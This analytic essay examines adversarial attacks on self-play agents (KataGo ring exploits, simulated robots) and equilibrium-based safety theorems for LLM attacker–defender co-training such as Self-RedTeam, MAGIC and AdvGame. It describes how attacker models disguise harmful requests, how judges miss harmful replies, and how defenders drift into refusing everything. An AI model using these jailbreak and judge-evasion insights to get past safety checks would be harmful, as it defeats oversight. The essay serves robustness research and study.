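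Exact answers are also possible in somewhat larger games. Leduc hold'em, played with six cards, has 936 decision situations, and *StratFormer* (2026) computes an equilibrium strategy for it with an exploitability below $10^{-6}$. The largest case that Lisý and Bowling mention is limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and about $10^{14}$ decision points. Researchers essentially solved it in 2015, using over 900 processor-years to produce an 11-terabyte strategy.

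Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, trained two small language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, with a penalty for being exploitable. They report zero exploitation for both in Kuhn poker, but they measured how much a fixed pool of adversarial opponents gained on average rather than trying all 64 strategies. They acknowledge that this differs from "true worst-case exploitability".

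Qwen's score against the adversarial pool fell from 0.705 before training to 0.000 at step 75, then rose to 0.847 by the end. Even the zero is doubtful evidence that Qwen was unexploitable at step 75. At the usual stakes, an unexploitable player loses at most 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, or about 0.06, against any opponent. At step 75, Qwen was losing 0.267 per hand to the supposedly cooperative opponents from its training, a separate group from the pool. Luck may explain part of this, since each opponent played only 120 hands, but more likely these opponents were exploiting a weakness that the adversarial pool had missed.

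### Simulated robots that fall over

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary blocker, trained alongside the runner, wins 47% of the time. The learned attacker wins 86% of the time. It stays on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over. By the argument above, the runner and its training opponent were not at equilibrium.

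Training the blocker took only 20 million time steps, which is less than 3% of the runner's own training and about eight hours on four processor cores. The attack works through what the runner sees. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time against the same blocker. Unusual behavior alone is not enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. A developer who had tested the runner only against unusual opponents that weren't trained to beat it would have found nothing wrong.

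Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. The new attacker used a different method, lying down where the runner would trip over it.

The attack did poorly in another game, where four-legged robots wrestle. Gleave and colleagues think these defenders are harder to fool because the attacker controls only 15 of their inputs, compared with 24 for humanoid wrestlers. That may be right, but a weak attacker would have produced the same result.

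### Superhuman Go programs

The robots' mediocre skill might explain that result, so Wang and colleagues chose KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which plays far better than any human. KataGo learned by self-play, and idealized versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium.

Wang and colleagues' first attacker used 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to end the game too early. When they added a rule that prevents this, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second attacker against the patched program. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

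The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond human strength. If each program plays each color equally often, the value of the game is 0. With payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least about 0.95 out of 1. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program with it more than 90% of the time.

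KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The old attacker then won 0 of 50 games against a retrained network that searched only 32 positions per move. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this up by testing three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on such positions for much longer. They also alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. In case the old network design caused the weakness, they built a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead. The table shows how new attackers did against each defense, with the original attack for comparison.

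| Defender | Positions searched per move | Attacker's compute, % of defender's | Attacker's win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 10 | 97 |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 10,000,000 | 10 | 72 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 6 | 91 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9 | 75 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 4,096 | 26 | 59 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 26 | 42 |
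| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467 | 78 |

The last attacker's compute looks large only because the vision transformer trained so briefly. Most of the attacks are variations on the ring, with differences that barely matter to a human player. The exception is the attack on the December 2023 version, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

The nine-round defense is closest to the co-training now common for language models. With moderate search, the defender usually beat every attacker it had trained against, but it remained vulnerable to new ones. Go should be an easier case than language, because the rules allow few moves and the programs are already superhuman.

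These results show how far a network can be from equilibrium after enormous amounts of self-play. They don't contradict any equilibrium theorem, because nobody had shown that KataGo was at equilibrium. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against itself leaves a program with too little variety. They suggest that training against a population of opponents, as PSRO does, might find and remove such weaknesses, but they didn't test this.

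The defenses did make attacks harder to find, and more search generally helped the defender. Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. Defending against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore make a Go program fully robust.

### When a failed attack is good evidence

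A failed attack is informative to the extent that the attack would have succeeded if there had been a weakness. Let $p$ be the probability, before the test, that a serious weakness exists, and let $q$ be the probability that the attack would find it if it did. After one failure, the probability of a weakness is

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)}.$$

Starting from $p=0.5$, a failed attack lowers the probability to 9% if $q=0.9$, but only to 47% if $q=0.1$. If the payload is in an audio file and the attacker can't produce audio, $q=0$ and the probability stays at 50% however many attacks fail.

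The best way to estimate $q$ is to run the attack on defenders with known weaknesses, as Timbers and colleagues did in their small games. This works only if the unknown weaknesses are about as easy to find as the known ones, and they may be harder to find. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many people used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before.

The attacker must also train against the final version of the defender. Those 0 wins in 50 games came from an attacker that had never trained against the new network. They are good evidence that this attacker's true win rate was low, probably below 6%, but very poor evidence of how often an attacker trained against that network would win.

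Several attackers with different starting points give a better estimate of a defender's worst case than one does. In the nine-round experiment, three of the intermediate defenders seemed unusually robust because their own attackers did badly against them. The final attacker later beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. Another attacker won 81% of games against the final defender when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. A different attacker won 59% at the higher setting, so the first attacker's low win rate did not show that more search had solved the problem. Attacks on image models have also failed because a defense gave them misleading gradients.

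A failed attack is strong evidence of robustness if the method reliably finds known weaknesses of a similar kind, several attackers have trained for a long time against the final defender, and those attackers had at least the access and actions that real attackers will have. It supports a claim about attackers with similar methods and budgets, which may be all a developer needs. A claim about every attacker requires $q$ to be 1 for every possible weakness. Establishing that takes an exhaustive search, as in Kuhn poker, or a proof that bounds exploitability from above.

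A developer could settle for making attacks require a lot of compute. Tseng and colleagues measure this as the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. But this measure is one-sided in the same way, because each successful attack shows only that the minimum is no higher than the compute that attack used. Even before any attack, the compute needed to win half the games is no more than it took to train the defender, since a copy of the defender would win half the time.

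## What do the equilibrium theorems for language models prove?

However long a developer tests a model, there may still be a better attack than the ones tried. Two papers from 2026 offer theorems instead. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely, and they use this result to motivate Self-RedTeam, their self-play training method. Wen and colleagues prove a stricter version for MAGIC, which trains the attacker and the defender as separate models. The first theorem needs some repairs, but both are essentially correct. However, to know that a trained model is at equilibrium, a developer would already have to know nearly everything the theorems would show about it.

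### The case for self-play

In the 2025 talk, Jaques blames the lack of safety guarantees on the way developers usually look for weaknesses. One team attacks a frozen model and gives the successful attacks to another team, which trains the model on them. According to Jaques, this keeps finding the same few exploits and leaves the model open to new ones. If both sides learn at once, the defender patches each attack as soon as the attacker finds it. The attacker then gains nothing by repeating itself and must try new attacks, so Jaques argues that it will "eventually cover the entire space of attacks".

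Self-RedTeam does this with one model that plays both roles under different instructions. The attacker gets a seed prompt and rewrites it to mislead the defender. The seed is either a harmful request or a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Each role can reason privately before it writes. A separate classifier then judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.

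The attacker's incentive to move on doesn't ensure full coverage. Two learners can keep cycling through the same strategies, and an attacker whose attempts all fail gets no information about what to try next. The theorem avoids these problems because it concerns only the point where neither player can improve.

### Theorem 1

Let $r(x,y)$, the judge's score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, be the defender's payoff in a zero-sum game. An unsafe reply scores −1, and a safe reply scores between 0 and 1, depending on its quality. Liu and colleagues assume that a plain refusal scores exactly 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. Their Theorem 1 is that if the attacker and the defender are at a Nash equilibrium and $\pi^*(x)$ is the defender's reply to $x$, then

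$$r(x,\pi^*(x))\ge0\qquad\text{for every prompt }x.$$

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt $x_0$.
2. An attacker that always sent $x_0$ would hold the defender to −1. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching, so its current policy must already hold the defender to −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would score 0 against that same attacker.
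4. The defender would therefore gain by switching to refusals, so the pair was not at equilibrium after all.

This is a special case of the minimax guarantee. A defender that refuses everything has a security level of 0, so the value of the game is at least 0. An equilibrium defender gets at least that value against every attacker, including one that always sends $x_0$.

The argument above assumes only that refusals score higher than unsafe replies, so it would still hold if refusals scored −0.5.

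Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and is "not a guarantee of convergence to one". Their abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning includes the same qualification, and Jaques repeated it at the end of the talk.

The proof also relies on changing one player's policy while the other's stays fixed, but in Self-RedTeam the two roles share all their weights, so an update to one generally changes the other. Paulus and colleagues raise the related objection that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted correctly "will necessarily be unsafe" as a defender. "Necessarily" seems too strong if the developer controls the instructions that select the role, but anyone can supply the attacker's instructions to a model with public weights.

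### What if the replies are random?

Theorem 1 assumes that the defender's reply is a fixed function of the prompt, but language models usually sample their replies. For sampled replies, the same argument shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0.

A small example shows how much this allows. Suppose there are two possible prompts, with these scores for the defender.

| Prompt | Refuse | Answer safely | Answer dangerously |
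|---|---|---|---|
| How do I build a bomb? | 0 | not possible | −1 |
| How do I clean an oven? | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the attacker always asks about the bomb and the defender always refuses. If someone asks about the oven, the defender gives good advice half the time and otherwise recommends mixing chemicals that produce a toxic gas. The average score on the oven question is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by asking it. The defender can't gain either, because it already gets the best possible score on the only question it receives. These strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though half of the defender's replies about ovens would be dangerous.

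In general, if the safe replies to a prompt score $c$ and the defender gives an unsafe one with probability $p$, the theorem requires only that

$$-p+(1-p)\,c\ge0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p\le\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The largest possible $p$ is 1/2 when $c=1$ and 0 when $c=0$, as with the bomb question. The weaker theorem therefore rules out unsafe replies on any prompt where no safe reply scores better than a refusal. It can allow them on prompts where the defender could earn a high score and can give up some of it.

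Removing the randomness after training doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues trained at temperature 1, where the model samples from its own probabilities, but ran their safety tests at temperature 0, where it always takes the likeliest next token. Suppose a defender has four possible one-token replies to a prompt, a harmful one with probability 40% and three harmless ones with 20% each. If the harmful reply scores −1 and the harmless ones score 1, the average is 0.2, which satisfies the bound, but at temperature 0 the defender gives the harmful reply every time.

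### The constrained game

Self-RedTeam's training score includes terms that the theorem leaves out. Both roles receive a bonus for keeping to the required format, and the attacker receives another if its rewrite stays in the seed's category, harmful or harmless. Liu and colleagues interpret these bonuses as limits on the policies each player may use. A valid attacker must "remain capable of producing benign prompts", and a valid defender must not refuse harmless requests. They write that, with these limits, Theorem 1 "applies verbatim".

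The proof doesn't carry over as written because it relies on two policies that these limits appear to exclude. One is an attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt and so never produces a harmless one, and the other is a defender that refuses everything, including harmless requests.

Suppose the attacker sends $x_0$ as often as the limits allow, but half of its prompts must be harmless, as among the training seeds. If the defender scores −1 on $x_0$ and 1 on the harmless prompts, its average is 0. Refusing the harmful prompts might be better for the defender, but comparing this average with the minimum of 0 doesn't prove it, because the two are equal.

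The proof does work if each player changes its behavior on only one category at a time. Suppose $x_0$ is a harmful prompt that gets an unsafe reply. The attacker can keep its harmless prompts and replace all its harmful ones with $x_0$. At equilibrium this can't lower the defender's score, so the defender must already be scoring −1 on every harmful prompt it receives. The defender can then raise its score by refusing the harmful prompts and keeping its replies to harmless ones the same. Both changes stay within the limits, so the proof again reaches a contradiction.

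If $x_0$ is a harmless request that gets a harmful reply, the same steps work as long as every harmless request has a safe reply that isn't a refusal. Theorem 1 didn't need this assumption, and whether it holds depends on the judge. If the judge wrongly labels a disguised request for a weapon recipe as harmless, a valid defender can't refuse it and has to find some other safe reply.

The repaired theorem gives the same result as the original for every prompt a valid attacker may send. It also assumes that the limits fix only the share of prompts in each category and leave the attacker free to choose the prompts within it. If replies are random, the theorem again bounds only the average.

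Training doesn't strictly enforce these limits, because a player that breaks one only loses its bonus. Liu and colleagues argue that with large enough bonuses, the solution is close to an equilibrium of the constrained game. They don't calculate how close it is for the bonuses they used.

### MAGIC's stricter equilibrium

The defender in the oven example could answer badly because nobody asked it about ovens. The standard remedy in game theory is subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each player to act optimally in every situation that could arise, including those that never come up when both play their equilibrium policies. Wen and colleagues adopt it for MAGIC. The defender must maximize its expected score on each prompt separately, and the attacker must do as well as possible against that defender.

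They define a reply as unsafe if its score is negative and safe otherwise. Their Theorem 3.2 assumes that every prompt has at least one safe reply, such as a refusal. It states that at any subgame-perfect equilibrium, every reply the defender gives with positive probability is safe.

To prove it, fix a prompt $x$ and let $M(x)$ be the highest score of any reply to $x$. Since a safe reply exists, $M(x)\ge0$. The defender can average $M(x)$ by always giving a top-scoring reply. If it gave any lower-scoring reply with positive probability, its average would fall below $M(x)$, which is not optimal. Every reply an optimal defender gives therefore scores $M(x)$, which is at least 0.

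This closes the loophole in Theorem 1. In the oven example, the defender now has to give good advice every time. Wen and colleagues rightly point out that their guarantee covers each individual reply, whereas Theorem 1 allows unsafe replies if good ones make up for them on average. This difference comes from the requirement on prompts that the attacker never sends. Wen and colleagues attribute it to the order of moves and describe Self-RedTeam's game as simultaneous, but Self-RedTeam's defender also reads the prompt before answering.

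Wen and colleagues define what an optimal attacker does, but their proof uses neither that definition nor the zero-sum payoff. The theorem would hold for a defender with no opponent, as long as it gave a top-scoring reply to every prompt. Paulus and colleagues similarly observe that in their own game, the defender's problem doesn't depend on the attacker's policy and splits into a separate problem for each prompt.

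The theorem adds very little to its assumptions. It assumes that the defender gives the best available reply to every prompt and that a safe reply is always available. By definition, safe replies score higher than unsafe ones, so the defender's replies are safe. The hard part is getting a network to respond optimally to every possible prompt, and the theorem takes this as given. It also gives no reason to think that training against an attacker achieves this better than training on a large and varied set of prompts. There may well be good practical reasons to think so, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

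The theorem is still useful for checking the scoring. If an unsafe reply could outscore every safe one on some prompt, optimal play would be unsafe. MAGIC's scoring prevents this. A reply earns 1 if it is harmless and −1 if it is harmful, plus or minus 0.5 depending on whether the defender was right to refuse or comply. A refusal therefore scores at least 0.5, and a harmful reply scores at most −0.5.

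In practice, MAGIC's attacker has some influence on the defender's best reply. The 0.5 depends on whether the original seed was harmful, but the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the same prompt could have come from either kind of seed, whether the defender should refuse or help depends on which kind is more likely, and that depends on how the attacker rewrites seeds. This doesn't affect safety, because a harmless answer always scores 2 more than a harmful one.

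### How close to equilibrium is close enough?

No training run reaches an exact equilibrium, so it matters how the guarantees weaken nearby. Suppose that neither player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching policies. The defender's expected score is then at least $-\varepsilon$, because it could have refused everything, and no single prompt can lower the score by more than another $\varepsilon$. Every prompt therefore has an average score of at least

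$$-2\varepsilon.$$

If a defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt, any $\varepsilon$ below 1/2 rules out unsafe replies. Theorem 1's tolerance of fairly large errors is a strength.

It is hard to determine $\varepsilon$ because the attacker's possible gain depends on the worst prompt that exists, whether or not anyone has found it. If a defender of this kind fails on just one prompt out of $10^{500}$, $\varepsilon$ is at least 1/2, however well the defender does on the others. To show that the pair is near equilibrium, a developer would have to show that no such prompt exists, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove.

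Theorem 3.2 has a similar approximate version. If the defender's average score on a given prompt is within $\delta$ of the best possible, and every unsafe reply scores at least $g$ less than the best one, then the probability of an unsafe reply is at most $\delta/g$. With MAGIC's scores, $g$ is at least 2 when the defender can tell what kind of seed the prompt came from, so an average within 0.02 of the best would limit unsafe replies to 1%. But this requires a bound on $\delta$ for each prompt separately. Developers can measure the average score over the attacker's prompts, but that average doesn't bound $\delta$ for prompts the attacker doesn't send.

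### The effect of the KL penalty

Most of these training methods also use a KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), the same kind of penalty for leaving the starting policy that shifted the equilibrium of the inspection game. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the defender maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left(r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right).$$

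Moving a little probability from one reply to another changes this by the difference between the two replies in the quantity inside the brackets. At the optimum no such move helps, so that quantity must be the same for every reply. This gives the solution that Paulus and colleagues use:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential is never zero. Any unsafe reply that the starting model could give therefore keeps some probability, even at the exact optimum.

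How much it keeps depends on $\beta$. If a safe reply scores 1 and an unsafe one −1, the gap is 2, and training multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by $e^{-2/\beta}$. The table shows the result for two prompts, one that the starting model answers unsafely 50% of the time and one that it answers unsafely 99% of the time.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Unsafe replies, from 50% | Unsafe replies, from 99% |
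|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $1.4\times10^{-87}$ | $1.4\times10^{-87}$ | $1.4\times10^{-85}$ |
| 0.1 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | $2.0\times10^{-7}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 1.8% | 64% |

Liu and colleagues used a weight of 0.01. At that weight, the leftover probability technically contradicts the theorem's guarantee, but it is too small for anyone ever to see such a reply. With a weight of 0.5, a strong jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) would still work most of the time at the exact optimum.

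Paulus and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.1, but their scores are on a different scale. Their judge compares two replies at a time, and they infer the scores from how often it prefers one to the other. A gap of 2 means that it prefers the safe reply 88% of the time. The penalty leaves more probability on the unsafe reply when the judge is less certain. On a borderline prompt where the judge prefers the safe reply only 60% of the time, the gap is about 0.4, and an unsafe reply that started at even odds would keep a probability of about 1.7%.

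These figures describe the optimum of the penalized problem, which real training doesn't reach. Liu and colleagues stopped after 200 steps, and in tests their models gave harmful replies far more often than the first row of the table would suggest.

The penalty also helps, because Self-RedTeam applies it to the attacker too. At equilibrium, the attacker therefore gives at least a tiny probability to every prompt that the starting model could write. The defender is then rewarded for answering all of them well, and the bad advice about ovens disappears from the exact equilibrium. In training, though, a prompt with a probability of $10^{-40}$ never comes up, so the defender learns nothing from it directly.

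Wen and colleagues set the weight of MAGIC's KL penalty to 0. But a language model computes its probabilities with softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. When the model samples from its full distribution, every possible reply therefore has some chance of appearing, including the unsafe ones. Such a model cannot be exactly at the equilibrium that Theorem 3.2 describes, so only the approximate version could apply to it.

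### Has anyone shown that training converges?

Liu and colleagues report that their defender's rate of harmless replies settled near 100% during training. They take this as a sign that training was moving toward the safe region the theorem predicts. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other and concluded that the game gradually reaches an equilibrium.

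Both findings show that the attackers in these runs had stopped making much progress. KataGo also looked stable against its own training opponent until someone trained a new attacker against it. In one test, Wen and colleagues' final defender still gave harmful replies to 9% of their own attacker's prompts, according to a different judge model from the one used in training. At a subgame-perfect equilibrium under that judge, the figure would be zero.

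An older paper, *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* by Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), did try to prove convergence. They introduced the Red Teaming Game, which they believed was the first game-theoretic treatment of the problem. An attacking "red team" and a defending "blue team" take turns over several rounds of conversation. In each round, the blue team loses points for a toxic reply, gains points for a non-toxic one and gets 0 for a neutral one. The red team's score is the negative of the blue team's.

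Ma and colleagues treat entire language models as the moves in the game, because solving the conversation word by word would be infeasible. They apply PSRO, the population method described earlier, with a bonus for attacks that differ from those already in the population.

Their Proposition 1 states that the process converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The proof relies on a known result about fictitious play, a procedure in which each player repeatedly moves its policy a little toward a best response to its opponent. In zero-sum games this converges even if the responses are only approximately best, provided that their errors shrink to zero. The steps must also shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The proposition requires only that they shrink faster than $1/\log t$, which would allow steps of $1/t^2$. These have a finite sum, so the policies could settle before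 reaching equilibrium.

A bigger problem is that the proposition defines the best response as the best of all possible policies, including every possible attacker. In the experiments, Ma and colleagues searched for attackers with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that isn't guaranteed to find the best one. The proof therefore assumes a solution to the search problem that makes language models hard to certify.

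They tested the method on models with 3 billion parameters, in three-round conversations that opened with an attack from a dataset of human-written prompts. Over 15 iterations, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. Exploitability here is the total that the two teams could gain by switching strategies, measured in units of a toxicity score. In matches between differently trained teams, that score averaged roughly −10 to 10. The true exploitability may be higher, because nobody can compute a language model's exact best response.

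The blue team's failure rate on the opening attacks fell from 52% to 1%. In the later rounds, where the trained red team wrote the prompts, about 10% of attacks still succeeded at what Ma and colleagues call the equilibrium. Under their scoring, attacks could succeed this often even at an exact equilibrium. The blue team can guarantee itself a total score of 0 by always replying neutrally, so an equilibrium policy must average at least 0 per conversation. If non-toxic replies earned 2 points each and toxic ones lost 5, a blue team that gave toxic replies 10% of the time would still average 1.3 points per reply.

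## What does the training score leave out?

Theorem 1 guarantees that every reply from an equilibrium defender scores at least 0. Whether those replies are safe depends on the judge and on what the score measures. The judge may miss harmful replies, a defender that refuses everything may get the best possible score, and an attacker may want something other than the defender's loss. A conversation can also do harm even when every reply in it looks harmless.

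### Harm that the judge misses

In the game behind Theorem 1, a refusal scores 0, but a harmful reply that the judge misclassifies as safe and useful can score up to 1. An exact equilibrium may therefore contain such replies.

Self-RedTeam's actual score is harder to fool, because it combines the classifier's verdicts on the prompt and on the reply. If each of its two main parts is worth one point, the defender gains a point for a harmless reply and loses one for a harmful reply. It gains another point for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses one for doing the opposite.

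If the classifier correctly labels a prompt as harmful, a refusal scores 2, and a harmful answer that the classifier mislabels as harmless scores 0. A harmful answer scores 2, the same as a good answer, only if the classifier mislabels both the prompt and the answer. If the classifier made each mistake 10% of the time, independently, it would make both 1% of the time. But a disguise that hides the purpose of a prompt may well hide the purpose of the answer too, and if the two mistakes always occurred together, the classifier would make both 10% of the time.

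Co-training doesn't reward either player for finding these cases. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker gains nothing when the judge misses a harmful reply, but it does gain when the judge labels a harmless reply as harmful.

Training can also hide the problem. Suppose 300 of a model's 1,000 replies are harmful and the judge flags 270 of them. If training replaces those 270 with refusals and changes nothing else, 3% of the replies are still harmful, but the judge flags none of them, so its detection rate has fallen from 90% to zero.

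Liu and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that Self-RedTeam's gains are real. First, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with Qwen3Guard as the judge instead of WildGuard, the usual one. The resulting model did better than the WildGuard-trained model on 8 of 11 measures. On disguised harmful prompts from WildGuard's own test set, for example, attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time before training, 17.9% after training with WildGuard and 15.6% after training with Qwen3Guard. If the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard's quirks, the model trained with Qwen3Guard should have looked worse when WildGuard scored it.

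They also ran three automated attack methods and had other models judge the results. Attack success fell for all three methods on all three models tested. They then used four benchmarks that come with their own labels and report improvement on all of them, but some results got worse. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.1% of the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT before training and 95.8% after. A version of that model with its safety behavior removed answered 98.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest before training and 92.0% after.

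This is good evidence that the gains don't depend on one judge. It doesn't measure how many harmful replies all the judges miss, and they may well miss the same ones.

Self-RedTeam's defenders looked less robust when tested with new attackers and a stricter judge. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) trained attackers with their own method and tested them on these defenders using 100 harmful requests. The judge, GPT-5.4, counted an attack as successful only if the reply gave substantive harmful help. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time against the 3-billion-parameter defender and 18% against the 7-billion one. Because both the attackers and the judge were new, these figures don't show how much WildGuard had missed.

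Paulus and colleagues try to reduce judge error by having the judge compare two replies instead of scoring each one. They argue that absolute safety scores are hard to check because there is no ground truth and the same score can mean different things in different contexts. Comparisons are probably more reliable, but they only rank the two replies against each other. If both are harmful, the judge still picks one, and training makes that reply more likely relative to the other.

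### A defender that refuses everything

A defender that refuses every request is useless, but it is optimal if the training score counts only safety. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for conversations of any fixed length. In its game, the defender gets −1 if a malicious conversation ends in harm and 0 otherwise, and the paper assumes that a conversation of only refusals never does harm.

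Under their Proposition 6.1, a defender that refuses everything scores 0 against every attacker. No defender can score more than 0, so constant refusal achieves the game's value of 0. Every attacker also gets 0 against this defender, so none can gain by switching, and constant refusal forms a Nash equilibrium with any attacker.

*The Attacker in the Mirror*, an earlier paper from the same group, has a similar result (Theorem 1) for the single-prompt game, where helpful replies score above 0. If the attacker sends only prompts on which no reply can beat a refusal, a defender that refuses everything is at equilibrium, and so is an "oracle", the paper's term for a defender that refuses only when it has to and otherwise gives the best possible answer. In the earlier example, the attacker always asks about the bomb, so the defender may either refuse the oven question or answer it perfectly.

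A zero-sum game has only one value, so both defenders get the same payoff, 0, even though the paper presents them as the equilibria with the lowest and highest payoffs for the defender. They differ only on questions the attacker never asks, so the equilibrium payoff can't distinguish them.

Self-RedTeam's full score removes the bad equilibrium. With one point for each part, the defender scores 2 for refusing a harmful prompt and 0 for refusing a harmless one. An attacker facing a defender that always refuses would therefore send harmless prompts, and the defender would do better by answering them. This works as long as the classifier labels the prompts correctly and the harmless ones have safe answers. Half of the training seeds are harmless, so the defender regularly sees requests it should answer. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) similarly uses harmless requests for half of each training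 batch and gives safety and helpfulness equal weight.

Models can still become too prone to refusing harmless requests. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without letting it reason privately before answering, it answered only 52.8% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, versus 93.6% with that reasoning. They also tested LLM-LAT, a rival defense that trains against disturbances to a model's internal activity. It eliminated nearly all harmful replies, but the share of ordinary harmless requests that Llama answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

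*Reflections and Fragments* proposes making safety a strict requirement and maximizing helpfulness subject to it. Let $\mathcal D_0$ be the set of defenders that no attacker can ever make fail, and let $B(\pi,\omega)$ be the average helpfulness of defender $\pi$, from 0 to 1, in a harmless conversation of type $\omega$. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi\in\mathcal D_0}\;\min_{\omega}\;B(\pi,\omega).$$

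A defender that always refuses is in $\mathcal D_0$ but has a helpfulness of 0, so any defender that never fails and is always somewhat helpful beats it.

Getting into $\mathcal D_0$ is difficult because, as with MAGIC's exact equilibrium, a language model that samples from its full distribution can't qualify unless something else blocks its harmful replies. A developer could instead accept a small probability of failure, but would still have to show that no attacker can push the probability above that limit. In their experiments, La Malfa and colleagues use a more conventional reward that combines several outcomes.

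### When the attacker's loss isn't the defender's gain

In a zero-sum game, anything that hurts the defender helps the attacker. Paulus and colleagues, who call their method AdvGame, argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy. For harmless requests, their judge prefers helpful answers, and for harmful ones it prefers deflections, which offer safe information on a related subject. Gibberish is neither, so a zero-sum attacker can win by provoking it and never learn to extract anything harmful. They expect zero-sum training to end far from equilibrium, with a defender that isn't robust.

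AdvGame rewards the attacker only when it draws a proper answer to an original request that is harmful, or a proper deflection of one that is harmless. A rewrite that changes the meaning of the request always ranks below one that preserves it. The table illustrates this with made-up scores for a harmful request.

| Reply to a harmful request | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
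| Deflection | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Harmful answer | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The severity of the gibberish problem depends on the judge. Self-RedTeam's classifier looks only for harm and refusal. If it labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, a defender that answers a harmless request with gibberish gets the full score. Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. Training Qwen2.5-14B on the game's score alone lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 36.9% to 21.0%. They fixed this by also training on 30,000 ordinary examples, which brought the win rate to 38.1%.

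AdvGame's scores no longer sum to zero, so equilibrium does not guarantee worst-case protection. In a zero-sum game, an attacker that could push an equilibrium defender below the game's value would raise its own payoff by doing so, which contradicts equilibrium. With separate payoffs, the attacker may gain nothing by causing the defender's worst case.

Suppose a defender can either specialize in recognizing disguised requests, in which case it fails on strange text, or be fairly good at handling both. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's.

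| | Attacker disguises a request | Attacker provokes gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist defender | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| All-round defender | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, −1 |

This attacker always prefers disguises, so the only equilibrium uses the specialist defender, which gets a payoff of 1. An attacker who prefers gibberish can reduce that defender's payoff to −1. If the attacker's payoffs were the negatives of the defender's, the equilibrium would use the all-round defender, which is guaranteed at least 0.5.

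For a chatbot, this may be a good trade, because someone who makes it produce gibberish usually spoils only their own conversation. But the developer has to be sure every failure that matters appears in the attacker's score.

Other guarantees also fail when the game isn't zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy guarantees the defender at least the game's value against any attacker. Now suppose both players get 2 if they both choose the first option, 1 if they both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. Both matching pairs are equilibria, but one is worth twice as much as the other, so the game has no single value. A defender playing the strategy from one equilibrium gets 0 against an attacker playing the strategy from the other.

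The defender's security level still makes sense because it depends only on the defender's own payoff. Minimax-Q never uses the attacker's payoff, so the policy it finds would keep its guaranteed minimum whatever the attacker wanted, though the policy might no longer be part of an equilibrium.

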